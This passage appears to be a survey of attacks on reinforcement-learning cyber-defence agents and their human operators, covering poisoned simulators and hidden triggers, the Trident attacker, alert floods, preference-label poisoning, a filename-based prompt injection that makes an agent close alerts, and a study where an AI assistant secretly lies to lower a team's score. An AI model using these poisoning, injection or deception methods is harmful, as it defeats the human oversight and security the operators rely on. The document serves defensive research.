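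The researchers tried weaker attackers because unlimited access to every reading is unrealistic. Limiting the attacker to two machines of each kind helped the defenders, but they still saved fewer than half as many machines as they did without an attack. An attacker who couldn't inspect the defender's model and practised on a substitute did only slightly less damage. Interfering in just the first three steps of each episode also worked.

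*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) used a network of 100 machines and let the attacker see only 34 or 51 of them. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker could falsify the readings of ten machines, at most four at a time, and compromised the critical server in almost every run. The researchers concluded that keeping a model secret is not an effective protection.

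Two assumptions still favoured the attacker. Han and colleagues chose the ten machines by running an unrestricted attack and noting which false readings it used most, while a real intruder could use only the machines they had managed to enter. The study also assumed that the defender learns from the network under attack. This is realistic for a system that keeps retraining in operation, but most CAGE defenders finish learning in a simulator that the intruder never accesses.

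False readings during training can ruin a defender, but the damage also depends on the set-up. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks* (Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen, 2023), the attacker had a full view of the network and access to the defender's model and training experiences. The defenders could still protect the network, whether or not the games included false readings.

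### Poisoned environments and hidden triggers

An attacker who can't reach the live network might alter the simulator. For example, they could change its code so that removing an intruder always works, even when the intruder has root access. The defender would then learn never to restore a machine, because removal seems to work every time without a penalty. It would score very well in training, but on a real network it would fail to remove any intruder with root access.

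Accidental defects in shared research code offer some evidence of how long such a change could go unnoticed. Rice and colleagues found several in CAGE 4 and the code built on it. The simulator silently discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy, and it deducts a point for a discarded restore as if the restore had happened. KEEP's published training program trains on a single network layout and throws away 20 of every 25 episodes it generates. Most of these problems had gone unreported since the competition in 2024, although several research groups had built on the code. None of the faults in the training program was visible in the finished model.

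Ordinary variation between training runs can also hide sabotage. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP with repaired code and three different random seeds, the final scores were −190, −219 and −317. If a poisoned simulator lowered a defender's score by 100 points, the defender's developers could easily attribute the drop to chance.

A *hidden trigger*, or backdoor, is harder to notice because the defender behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its observations. During training, the attacker adds the pattern to a small share of the observations and changes the reward so that the policy learns to take a harmful action whenever the pattern is present. Mohan and colleagues name TrojDRL as an example of such an attack on RL agents. A similar attack can use false ratings from people.

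Performance tests are unlikely to find a trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger is a particular combination of 20 yes-or-no entries, each equally likely to be yes or no. It would appear about once in a million observations. A thorough test of 1,000 episodes with 100 steps each produces 100,000 observations, so it has only about a 9% chance of including the trigger even once. Robustness under the earlier definition can still be very poor, because the set of attackers includes one who knows the trigger.

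Triggers also avoid some of the limits on falsifying observations. The attacker can choose in advance a pattern that ordinary network activity will produce, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the policy. The main difficulty is gaining access to the training process. A company that downloads a finished defender relies on everyone who had access to its code, data and weights.

### Opponents that exploit a policy

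An attacker can also defeat a defender without falsifying anything. Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea of an *adversarial policy* in a 2020 paper on simulated two-player sports. They froze a well-trained player and used RL to train opponents against it. Some opponents won without playing the game well. For example, one goalkeeper collapsed into a strange position unlike any the striker had encountered, and the striker failed to score. The frozen player did much better against these opponents when it could not observe their positions, so their odd behaviour had worked by confusing the player.

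Freezing the defender makes the attacker's problem an ordinary Markov decision process. If b is the attacker's action and the defender follows policy π, the attacker faces the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

The defender's choices become part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can use any RL algorithm to look for the best response to them. If the defender has only partial observations, its policy π depends on what it sees instead of on the state s. The attacker's reward can be the defender's reward with the sign reversed, as in Shaikh and colleagues' CAGE 4 tests.

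Developers usually do the reverse and train a defender against a fixed attacker. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming a fixed environment in security. They reviewed 66 papers that apply deep RL to security, looked for 11 kinds of methodological mistake and found an average of 5.8 per paper.

### Trident

The largest test of network defenders against trained attackers is Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues' *Trident* (August 2026). For each episode, their attacker writes a complete program to run against the defender, rather than choosing one action at a time. It uses three small language models. The first summarises the log of an earlier attack, the second plans a new strategy and is the only one that learns, and the third turns the plan into code.

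The planner learns by comparing several attempts. From the same summary it produces eight plans, and software scores each resulting attack from its log, with points for gaining access or causing an impact and deductions for failed actions. A plan's advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If the eight attacks average 10 points with a standard deviation of 4, a plan that scores 16 has an advantage of 1.5. Training then makes similar plans more likely. Code that tries to read hidden information, such as which machines are decoys, receives a heavy penalty.

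In CAGE 4, Trident adjusts the standard scripted attacker by changing which machine the attacker works on, how likely each action is and how the attacker interprets its observations. In CyberWheel, it changes only the choice of target. It adds no new kinds of attack in either environment. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each defender and kept the defenders frozen. They also trained an ordinary PPO attacker against each defender.

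Each CAGE 4 figure below is the defender's mean return over 500 episodes, repeated in three runs. The CyberWheel figures come from 188 episodes per run on a network of 15 machines.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Trident | Decline under Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| HMARL3 (H-MARL Expert) | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
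| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| PPO defender in CyberWheel | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

The average decline for the four CAGE 4 defenders was 628%. Training the planner made the attacks more damaging. The same language model without that training caused an average decline of 183%, even though that figure excludes programs that crashed. The differences are far too large to be noise. Rice and colleagues estimate that a mean over 100 episodes typically varies by about 6 points for KEEP against the standard attacker and about 32 against a much more damaging one.

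In CyberWheel, an ordinary PPO attacker was enough to wipe out this defender's reward. It did slightly more damage than Trident, but the gap of about 100 points is small next to the starting score of 4,575, and Trident's result had a standard deviation of 49 points across runs.

The defender's reward comes from decoys, so it falls when the attacker stops attacking them. One of Trident's programs stopped attacking a machine after three suspicious failures, which is a sensible way to avoid decoys. An attacker that did nothing would also keep the defender from earning this reward. The fall from 4,575 to 36 shows that the deception stopped working, but the reward alone doesn't show how many real servers the attacker damaged.

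In CAGE 4, the PPO attacker was much weaker than Trident, although it had more than three times as many simulator steps to learn from. HMARL4 even got a better return against it than against the scripted attacker. The PPO attacker could choose from the same actions as the script, so a well-trained one should have done at least about as much damage. This one evidently didn't learn a good strategy, so the result doesn't show that Trident would outperform every RL attacker.

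### Why the average of 628% is misleading

A percentage decline depends on both the damage and the starting score. HMARL4's return fell by 1,301 points under Trident and ended as the worst of the four. Its percentage decline was still the smallest, at 138%, because it had started badly. H-MARL Expert's return fell by only 717 points, but that was a 541% decline. Averaging the percentages therefore gives the most weight to damage against defenders that started well. Adding up the four defenders' losses before calculating the percentage gives an increase of 376%, from 1,447 to 6,892 points.

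The starting score also depends on what the simulator counts. Against the standard attacker, KEEP loses about 187 points, including 77 in penalties for restoring machines. Rice and colleagues' more damaging attacker raises the total loss to 1,116, an increase of about 500%. Without the restore penalties, the loss would rise from 110 to about 1,042, an increase of about 850%, although the extra damage is practically the same. CyberWheel's positive scores make percentages even harder to compare, since a fall to zero counts as a drop of only 100%. Masukawa and colleagues sensibly left that result out of their average.

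The returns themselves are a better basis for comparison, and they show serious damage to every defender. It is not entirely clear which version of KEEP Trident attacked, because Rice and colleagues found that the model in Trident's public files has different training settings from those in the paper.

### A simple change of priorities

Trident's language models may not have been needed against every defender. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker by hand, called Wrecker, that uses the same kinds of adjustment as Trident but no learning. It gains root access faster, causes damage more often once it has root, and targets machines it already controls 64% of the time. Against Wrecker, KEEP's return fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843, almost the same as its −850 against Trident. Trident did much more damage to the retrained version of KEEP it was tested on, so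 its search still found something that Wrecker lacks. Wrecker's design may also have drawn on Trident, which came first and whose published programs already favoured machines under the attacker's control.

Rice and colleagues then varied the attacker's priorities in steps. With the faster actions alone, KEEP scored −317. When the attacker also gave 16% of its attention to machines it already controlled, KEEP scored −539, and at 32% it scored −773. Returning to captured machines therefore caused most of the drop in KEEP's score.

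Judging from the audit's figures, a hand-written defender that could see every intruder would have lost only about 275 points against Wrecker, so KEEP's regret was at least about 840 points. Part of that gap exists because KEEP has to work from incomplete alerts.

These results make the weakness seem more ordinary than the one in the collapsing goalkeeper example. Any competent intruder would use a machine after capturing it, but the standard attacker spends much of its time elsewhere, so the defenders had learned to protect a network from an unusually wasteful opponent. Better scripted attackers would expose some of the problem without any language model, though testing with them can't rule out stranger weaknesses that only a search would find.

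### Whether an intruder could do the same

Trident's planner learned from about 2,400 practice attacks on each CAGE 4 defender. An intruder can't practise that often on a company's live network without someone noticing. They could practise privately on a copy of the defender, which is easy to get for published research models and possible to get for a commercial product that many companies buy. Retraining the defender for each customer would make the copy less accurate, but Han and colleagues' experiments with substitute models suggest that an attack can still work when the copy differs somewhat from the real defender.

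An attacker may not need to rehearse against a defender to defeat it. Wrecker increased the losses of both KEEP and H-MARL Expert about sixfold without having been trained against either. The two defenders have quite different designs, but they share a simulator and a standard opponent, so they may have developed the same weaknesses. An intruder who knows how researchers usually train defenders could guess some of those weaknesses without seeing the product.

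No human took part in the Trident experiments, so each defender faced hundreds of damaging attacks without anyone to notice the pattern, change its priorities or take over. Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor that could see every intruder and order restores. When it waited for the agents to finish their current actions, it recovered 67% of the extra loss that Wrecker caused KEEP and 59% of the extra loss for H-MARL Expert. A human supervisor would instead have to work from the same incomplete alerts as the defender, and the attacker could try to mislead both.

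## How attackers can exploit the human's role

A person working with an agent may notice that an attacker has misled it, but that person is also another target. An attacker can overload the operator's attention, exploit their trust in the agent, corrupt the feedback they give it, or turn the agent against them. Only parts of this have been shown on real security systems.

| Channel | What the attacker has to do | Shown in network defence | Inferred from simulations or other fields |
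|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Trigger many alerts | Tools can set off false alarms in a real intrusion detector | How badly a flood impairs analysts |
| Trust | Wait until analysts stop checking, or use gaps they leave after false alarms | Analysts rely heavily on AI output, and attacks can evade common detection rules | How often analysts would accept wrong advice |
| Feedback | Change analysts' answers or influence them | Very little, since few defence agents learn from analysts | A few well-chosen false answers can steer a model |
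| The agent itself | Control what the agent tells its operator | Security staff's warnings, but no measured effect on a SOC team | A lying assistant can lower a team's score |

### Overloading attention

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) compares analysts' attention to a server that an attacker floods with requests. The attacker launches feints, which are low-effort attacks meant to raise alerts, and hides a real attack among them. In an example from *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The attacker needs to know what triggers alerts but doesn't need to see the agent's policy or the analysts' queue.

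Suppose an agent normally defers 150 cases a day to a team that can review 200. One day an attacker provokes 500 more, and one of the resulting 650 cases is a real attack. If the analysts work in random order, they have a 200/650, or about 31%, chance of reviewing the real attack that day. Even if the attacker then stops, the chance that they have reviewed it by the end of the second day is only 54%. The first day leaves a backlog of 450 cases, which the team can reduce by only 50 a day, so it needs nine more days to catch up.

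If the agent sorts the queue by severity and ranks the real attack among the top 200 cases, the team reviews it on the first day. But sorting can also hurt, because an attacker who makes 200 feints look more serious than the real attack keeps the team from reviewing it that day.

Feints take far more effort to investigate than to produce. Analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert, according to a user study in *SherAgent* (2026). At that rate, 500 feints would take 83 to 167 hours to investigate, and a script could probably trigger them in minutes. A team that groups identical alerts could dismiss many at once, so the attacker would have to vary them. Feints are feasible on real systems. Huang and Zhu cite tools that trigger false alarms in Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, by imitating the patterns it looks for.

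A flood also makes it harder to finish investigating an alert. In *RADAMS*, software can make the next *m* alerts less noticeable while an operator inspects one. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate β and the inspection takes an average time *d*, a capable operator finishes before the next noticeable alert with probability

Σ e^(−βd) (βd)ⁿ / n!, summed from n = 0 to m.

If three alerts arrive on average during an inspection and the software hides none, the operator finishes it only 5% of the time. Hiding the next three raises this to 65%, but nobody inspects the hidden alerts, and one of them may be the real attack. In Huang and Zhu's simulations, hiding three alerts at a time reduced the expected cost of the attacks by 16–20%. The simulations involved no people, and their inspections averaged at most 20 seconds, so the result is weak evidence about investigations that take 20 minutes.

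An attacker might also influence who reviews a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) tested this with image classification and simulated experts. The attacker changed images slightly to mislead the rule that chose who would answer, without affecting the answers. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%, and to 13.4% when the attacker steered cases to an expert known to be weak. A rule trained to resist these attacks kept accuracy at 49.8% and 64.8% respectively, but lowered accuracy without an attack to 67.0%.

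In a SOC, an intruder might imitate a type of alert that usually goes to the least experienced analyst. But intruders can't adjust an agent's inputs as freely as they can adjust the pixels of an image, so the effect could be much smaller.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how it leads people to overlook problems the system didn't flag and to act on the system's wrong advice. In a SOC, an analyst might close an alert because the agent wrongly called it harmless, or approve isolating a healthy server. An attacker who can cause the agent's mistake may not need to deceive the analyst separately.

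Security staff consider over-reliance on language models a serious danger. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using these models. Over-reliance received the highest rating overall, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss attacks. One SOC manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted they didn't always check a model's output. These findings reflect what practitioners believe, as the study didn't measure their errors.

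In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), records from a working SOC show that analysts relied heavily on an AI assistant. The researchers built the assistant during more than a year of fieldwork, and analysts used it for the last four months. The analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the more they adapted it to their needs, the more comfortable they became trusting it. The output may have deserved that trust. To detect automation bias, the researchers would have needed to know how often analysts reused wrong output.

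Mohsin and colleagues saw trust develop in a similar way. Analysts first checked all of an assistant's suggestions by hand and later gave it more autonomy. This is reasonable if the assistant stays reliable, but it gives an attacker a reason to wait until the checking stops.

A model's mistakes are especially dangerous when it sounds confident. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people classify emails and 24 classify network traffic. Each person worked without help either first or last, and otherwise with a language model. With the model's help, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They also accepted its answers more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. None of the participants was a professional analyst, and each judged only two or three examples with the model's help, so the study is better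 evidence that this tendency exists than of how strong it is.

Training and real responsibility seem to reduce automation bias. On easy identification tasks in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, had a predicted 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own work. Experienced analysts may therefore be less vulnerable than many laboratory studies suggest, although mistakes an attacker has chosen are probably harder to spot than ordinary ones.

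### Disuse after false alarms

The opposite problem is disuse, in which people ignore a system or switch off parts of it after too many false alarms. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95% and cites research showing that operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. Analysts cope by looking only at alerts with high severity scores or suppressing whole groups of alerts, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

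These shortcuts can last for years. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore certain cases. For example, one rule raised an alert whenever someone deleted or disabled important scheduled tasks. Software upgrades kept triggering it, so a maintainer excluded actions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. An attacker using a machine account could then delete the same tasks without triggering that rule.

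Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular attack technique. For 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, an attacker without special privileges could exempt any program by giving it the right filename. The collection is public, so attackers can search it for such gaps. Companies may change the rules before using them, but the danger is real. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of the widely used rules they tested in a live company network.

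An attacker might even create the gap by repeating some harmless activity that triggers a rule until an analyst excludes it, then carrying out the real attack under the exclusion. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran didn't examine whether attackers do this, but the method would need no access to the agent or its training data.

Guarding against automation bias can make disuse worse, and vice versa. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would help the model catch more attacks at first, but the extra false alarms would also make people more likely to ignore it. One interviewee's model kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft. An analyst who gets used to dismissing those alerts could easily dismiss a real theft at the same hour.

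### Corrupting feedback

If an agent learns from analysts' answers, an attacker can try to change those answers, for example by editing closed tickets or taking over an analyst's account. Honest mistakes also mislead the agent, but they tend to be spread over many kinds of case, whereas an attacker can concentrate false answers where they matter.

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 comparisons used to train a defender concern a database server, and analysts preferred isolating it to watching it in nine of them. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these ten answers gives isolation a reward advantage of ln(9/1) = 2.2. If an attacker reverses five of the nine, only four answers favour isolation and the advantage becomes ln(4/6) = −0.41. The defender now learns to watch the server, although the attacker changed only 0.05% of the answers. A reward model that also learned from similar servers would be harder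 to manipulate. Five mistakes scattered at random across the 10,000 comparisons would have almost no effect on either model.

Recent work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences, confirms that it matters which answers an attacker targets. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can reverse stored answers but not add new ones. For a simple class of models trained directly on comparisons, reversing an answer changes the training update by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far.

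Under the Bradley-Terry model, a stored answer with probability p widens the reward gap with a strength of 1 − p, and the reversed answer narrows it with a strength of p. Reversing the answer therefore changes its effect on the gap by 1, whatever p is, so the attacker can calculate in advance which answers are worth reversing.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of reversals needed to steer a reward model towards a chosen target. Its method can also reduce an existing set of poisoned answers to a smaller one that produces the same reward. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add data may need a large amount of it, so adding new comparisons may be less efficient than reversing existing ones. This suggests that access to a SOC's stored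 feedback could be more dangerous than the ability to submit false feedback, though none of these papers tested a network defender.

False feedback can also change whether the agent or an analyst makes a decision. For example, an agent that is 80% confident about a certain type of alert would defer to analysts who have been right in 85 of 100 recorded cases. If an attacker's changes or honest errors made ten of those correct decisions look wrong in the records, the analysts' apparent accuracy would fall to 75% and the agent would start deciding alone.

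L2DHF reuses analysts' ratings for identical alerts, so an attacker might not need to alter any records. They could do something harmless that raises an alert, wait for an analyst to rate it normal, and then launch an attack that raises an identical alert, which no analyst would see. This works only if the two activities look the same in the data the system records.

Closing reports are risky training data for a related reason. In a SOC whose analysts reuse the assistant's output in over 90% of cases, training the assistant on those reports would make much of the "human" feedback the assistant's own work. If an attacker caused one wrong verdict, it could then enter the training data with a person's apparent approval.

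### Turning the agent against its operator

An attacker who controls what an agent reports can deceive the operator. If the agent is a language model, the attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding text in ordinary data in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. For instance, an intruder could give a file a name stating that an approved test is under way and that the agent should close any related alerts. The agent reads the filename in a log and writes a reassuring summary, and the analyst reads only the summary. Small policy networks don't read text, so this method doesn't work on them, but an attacker can still mislead them through false observations or poisoned training.

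Thurner and colleagues left such attacks off their list of risks, but many of the practitioners raised them. Red teamers, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them, worried most about models with powerful permissions. One had found a misconfigured Copilot assistant that gave access to every employee's salary. Another warned that running a model on the company's own servers doesn't remove the danger. These accounts make the threat credible but don't show how a compromised agent would affect a team's decisions.

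The closest experiment with people, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), used trivia questions. It studied 25 teams, each with three university students and an AI assistant. The assistant was right 75% of the time for ten rounds, then secretly tried to lower the team's score for fifteen rounds. With 13 teams, it chose when to lie using a model of trust learned from data, and scores fell significantly (p < 0.01). With the other 12, it used a model based on cognitive psychology, and the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), although the abstract calls both attacks effective.

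The teams learned to distrust the assistant only after they had lost points because of it, and they did not learn to trust their best player more. When the assistant gave a deliberately false answer, it matched the answer of the most accurate player among those who were wrong in that round. This agreement could make a human mistake look well supported.

No team had an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, so tiredness may explain some of the decline, but it doesn't easily explain why the learned attack did significantly more harm than the other one. Musaffar and colleagues also gave language models the teams' records and asked them to divide trust among the players and the assistant. The attack lowered these models' scores too, so a second AI reviewer would not necessarily solve the problem.

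Playing trivia is very different from SOC work. The students learned the right answer after every round, while analysts may learn it weeks later or never, so a lying agent could keep an analyst's trust for longer. But the learned attack depended on knowing immediately who had been right, and an attacker would often lack that information in a SOC. Analysts also have logs to check and more at stake than students playing a game. The experiment is good evidence that human oversight can fail against a deceptive assistant, but not of how often that would happen in a SOC.

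### Does human approval make an agent robust?

When a person must approve the agent's actions, an attacker who fools the agent still has to get past that person. This safeguard works only if the person has independent information, enough time, relevant skill and the willingness to disagree.

Suppose an attacker has fooled an agent into recommending that an analyst close an alert about a real intrusion. The analyst always has time to review the case, has evidence that the attacker hasn't touched in 80% of cases, recognises the attack from that evidence 90% of the time, and then overrules the agent 90% of the time. The probability of stopping the mistake is

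1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65.

If the attacker also floods the queue, as in the earlier example, the first factor falls to 0.31 and the result falls to 0.20, even though the analyst's skill and independence have not changed.

| Premise | What can break it | When it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | A compromised agent writes the only summary the analyst reads | The analyst can check a separate log or call the server's owner |
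| Enough time | Feints fill the queue | The analyst has few cases and the decision can wait |
| Relevant skill | The attacker steers cases to a weak reviewer or uses an unfamiliar technique | A specialist reviews a familiar kind of case |
| Willingness to disagree | The agent has been reliable for months or sounds certain | Rejecting a proposal is as easy as accepting it |

The last premise depends partly on the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that needs one click to accept an action but a completed form to reject it could therefore help an attacker.

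Poisoned feedback can bypass even an analyst who meets all four conditions. If the agent has learned from false records to decide a certain type of case alone, it won't refer those cases to the analyst.

People are most useful when they know something the attacker can't easily change. For example, an administrator who scheduled a backup knows whether a large data transfer at 2 a.m. is expected, even if an intruder has altered the logs and misled the agent.

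Human approval also protects better against harmful actions than against missed attacks. If an attacker tricks the agent into proposing to shut down a healthy server, the server keeps running even if nobody has time to review the proposal. But there may be no proposal to reject if the attacker tricks the agent into ignoring an intrusion. An organisation that relies on approval therefore needs people to review some of the cases in which the agent took no action.

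## How to make these systems robust and test them

An attacker can exploit a defender's policy, falsify its readings, corrupt its training or mislead its operator. No single protection answers all of these.

| Protection for the agent | Attack it answers | Kind of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against varied or learning attackers | Opponents that exploit the policy | Simulated networks and alert queues | Computing time, and sometimes a weaker defence against familiar attackers |
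| Ensembles | Opponents that exploit one policy, or small false readings | Simulated networks and simulated driving | Building and running several models |
| Certified bounds | False readings up to a stated size | Mathematical proof | Large models are hard to certify |
| Limits on actions | Tricks that provoke a harmful action | Simulated networks and simple grid games | The attacker can use up an allowance |
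| Run-time checks with a fallback | Situations unlike the training data | Simulated networks and robots | False alarms |
| Independent sensors | False readings | Reasoning from how the attacks work | More equipment to run and protect |

### Training against varied attackers

In 2023, Lohn and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether defenders need attacker agents. McFadden and colleagues later tested the simplest kind of attacker variety in MiniCAGE, the faster version of CAGE 2. They trained defenders against B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two, then tested each defender against all three. The table shows the average scores, where zero is the best possible.

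| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The mixed defender did better than each specialist against the attacker that specialist had not trained against, but scored about 20 points lower than each specialist did against its own attacker. Its lead over the B-line specialist in the last column is well within the margin of error. In the worst case, it did no better than the Meander specialist (−79.2 compared with −79.0). An even mixture therefore improves a defender's weakest result only if equal proportions happen to be the right ones.

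Training against more than one attacker doesn't always make a defender worse against each of them. King and colleagues' graph-based defender did slightly better against Meander when it had trained against both attackers than when it had trained against Meander alone. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports CAGE 2 scores of −15.9 and −20.8 for defenders facing the attacker they hadn't trained against. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison with MiniCAGE, but these results suggest that a defender's design affects how well it performs against a new opponent.

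### The double-oracle method

The double-oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, calculates the proportions by treating training as a game. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds the best response to an opponent.

1. Start with a few policies for each side and measure how every defender does against every attacker.
2. Solve this small game for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of mixtures in which neither side can do better by changing its own mixture.
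3. Train a new attacker against the defender's current mixture, and a new defender against the attacker's.
4. Add the new policies and solve the game again. Stop when neither new policy improves on the current mixture.

Suppose an analyst has time each day to investigate either the email alerts or the database alerts, and an attacker chooses one of these two routes. The table shows the defender's loss.

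| | Attack by email | Attack the database |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate email alerts | 0 | 6 |
| Investigate database alerts | 4 | 0 |

The method might start with a defender who always investigates email alerts and an attacker who always uses email, which gives a loss of 0. The attacker's best response is to switch to the database, which raises the loss to 6. The defender's best response is then to investigate database alerts, so each side now has two policies.

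Let p be the probability that the defender investigates email. The expected loss is 4(1 − p) from an email attack and 6p from a database attack. The defender does best when these are equal, at p = 0.4, where the expected loss is 2.4. By the same reasoning, the attacker does best by using email 60% of the time. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy, so the method stops. A defender who always investigated the database would lose 4 to an attacker who noticed and attacked only by email.

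The attacker can know the 40% figure without gaining anything, but must not know the day's choice in advance.

In a network simulator, each row or column is a complete trained policy, and step 3 takes two RL training runs. Researchers measure progress by *exploitability*, the most that either side could gain by switching policy. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) points out that the method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the full game only if the best responses are exact, and RL finds only approximate ones.

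A poorly trained attacker can therefore make the loop stop too early. For example, a double-oracle run that relied on the RL attackers tested by Shaikh and colleagues might have made their largest network look safe, although a language model could disrupt it.

### An early use: choosing which alerts to read

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) applied the method to alert prioritisation in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*. They used recorded network traffic and the intrusion detector Suricata, with seven kinds of attack and seven types of alert. The simulated network produced about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, and in a typical test the defender could investigate 1,000 alerts. The attacker knew which alerts were waiting, what the defender had investigated before and how it decided what to investigate, but not the result of its current random choice.

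Tong and colleagues report that the loop settled in fewer than 15 rounds and produced a policy 50% better than dividing investigations evenly among alert types. Dividing them evenly in turn worked better than following Suricata's own priorities. With a fixed order of priority, an attacker can tell which alerts nobody will read. Misjudging the attacker's resources raised the defender's loss by only about 5%.

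Preparing for the strongest attacker made the defence less effective against a weaker one. In a second test, on credit card fraud, an older method did 8–13% better against an attacker who greedily chose the most valuable fraud, but its losses rose by nearly 18% when the attacker planned carefully.

The human side of the model is much less realistic. Investigating 1,000 alerts every half hour, at 10 to 20 minutes each, would occupy 333 to 667 analysts. The model also assumes that checking any one of an attack's alerts is enough to detect the attack, so the analyst never makes a mistake.

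*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) kept the same game but trained both sides with an algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour. On the intrusion data, this lowered the defender's loss by a further 21% with a budget of 500 investigations, 17% with 1,000 and 5% with 1,500. The paper's headline figure of 30% comes from a test in which the defender expected the attacker to have twice the resources it actually had.

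### Training both sides since 2025

Recent work applies the method to agents that act on the network. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) let several learning algorithms propose a best response in each round, so one weak algorithm is less likely to end the search. They say the process takes a lot of computation and use reward shaping to speed it up. Frazer-Nash (2024) reports that BAE Systems used this approach in the PrimAITE simulator and made its defender less exploitable.

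*CyGym* (2025) addresses the large number of possible actions. A defender that can act on any combination of 20 machines at once has more than a million combinations to choose from, so the method uses learned value estimates to search only the promising ones. *PoolFlip* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving out the network and modelling a contest for control of shared resources. Its defenders coped with a range of evolving attackers, but they didn't have to find an intruder on a particular machine.

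Measuring the policies against one another soon takes more computation than any other step. Ten policies per side make 100 pairs and thirty make 900, and each pair needs many simulated episodes. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a method that simulates the pairs most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the results of the rest. When the fewest simulations were allowed, this method gave the least exploitable results in CyGym and in a new game where attackers use prompt injection against language-model agents. It also calculates an upper limit on exploitability, but the limit applies only to policies already in the game, so an attacker that nobody has trained could do more damage.

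Evidence from language models also suggests that training against attackers that learn produces better defenders. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker alongside a varied group of defending models. These defenders improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers. The attacks targeted the models themselves rather than a network.

The original CAGE 4 challenge trains only the defenders. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends it so that both teams can evolve. Masukawa and colleagues suggest that their Trident framework could also help train defenders. A convincing test would be to train KEEP or H-MARL Expert against attackers that also learn, then attack the trained defenders with a newly trained Trident.

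### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several models so that one model's weakness matters less. The defender's mixture in the double-oracle method is an ensemble that picks one policy at random. Other ensembles average their members' choices or use a selector to pick among them. Kiely and colleagues grouped the CAGE 2 entries into four classes, including ensembles, but hierarchical agents did best.

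Selectors can be a weakness. When King and colleagues tested the hierarchical entry called Cardiff against the slower Meander attacker, its selector chose the policy meant for the B-line attacker, and Cardiff did very badly. An intruder might cause the same mistake deliberately by imitating one kind of attacker for the first few moves.

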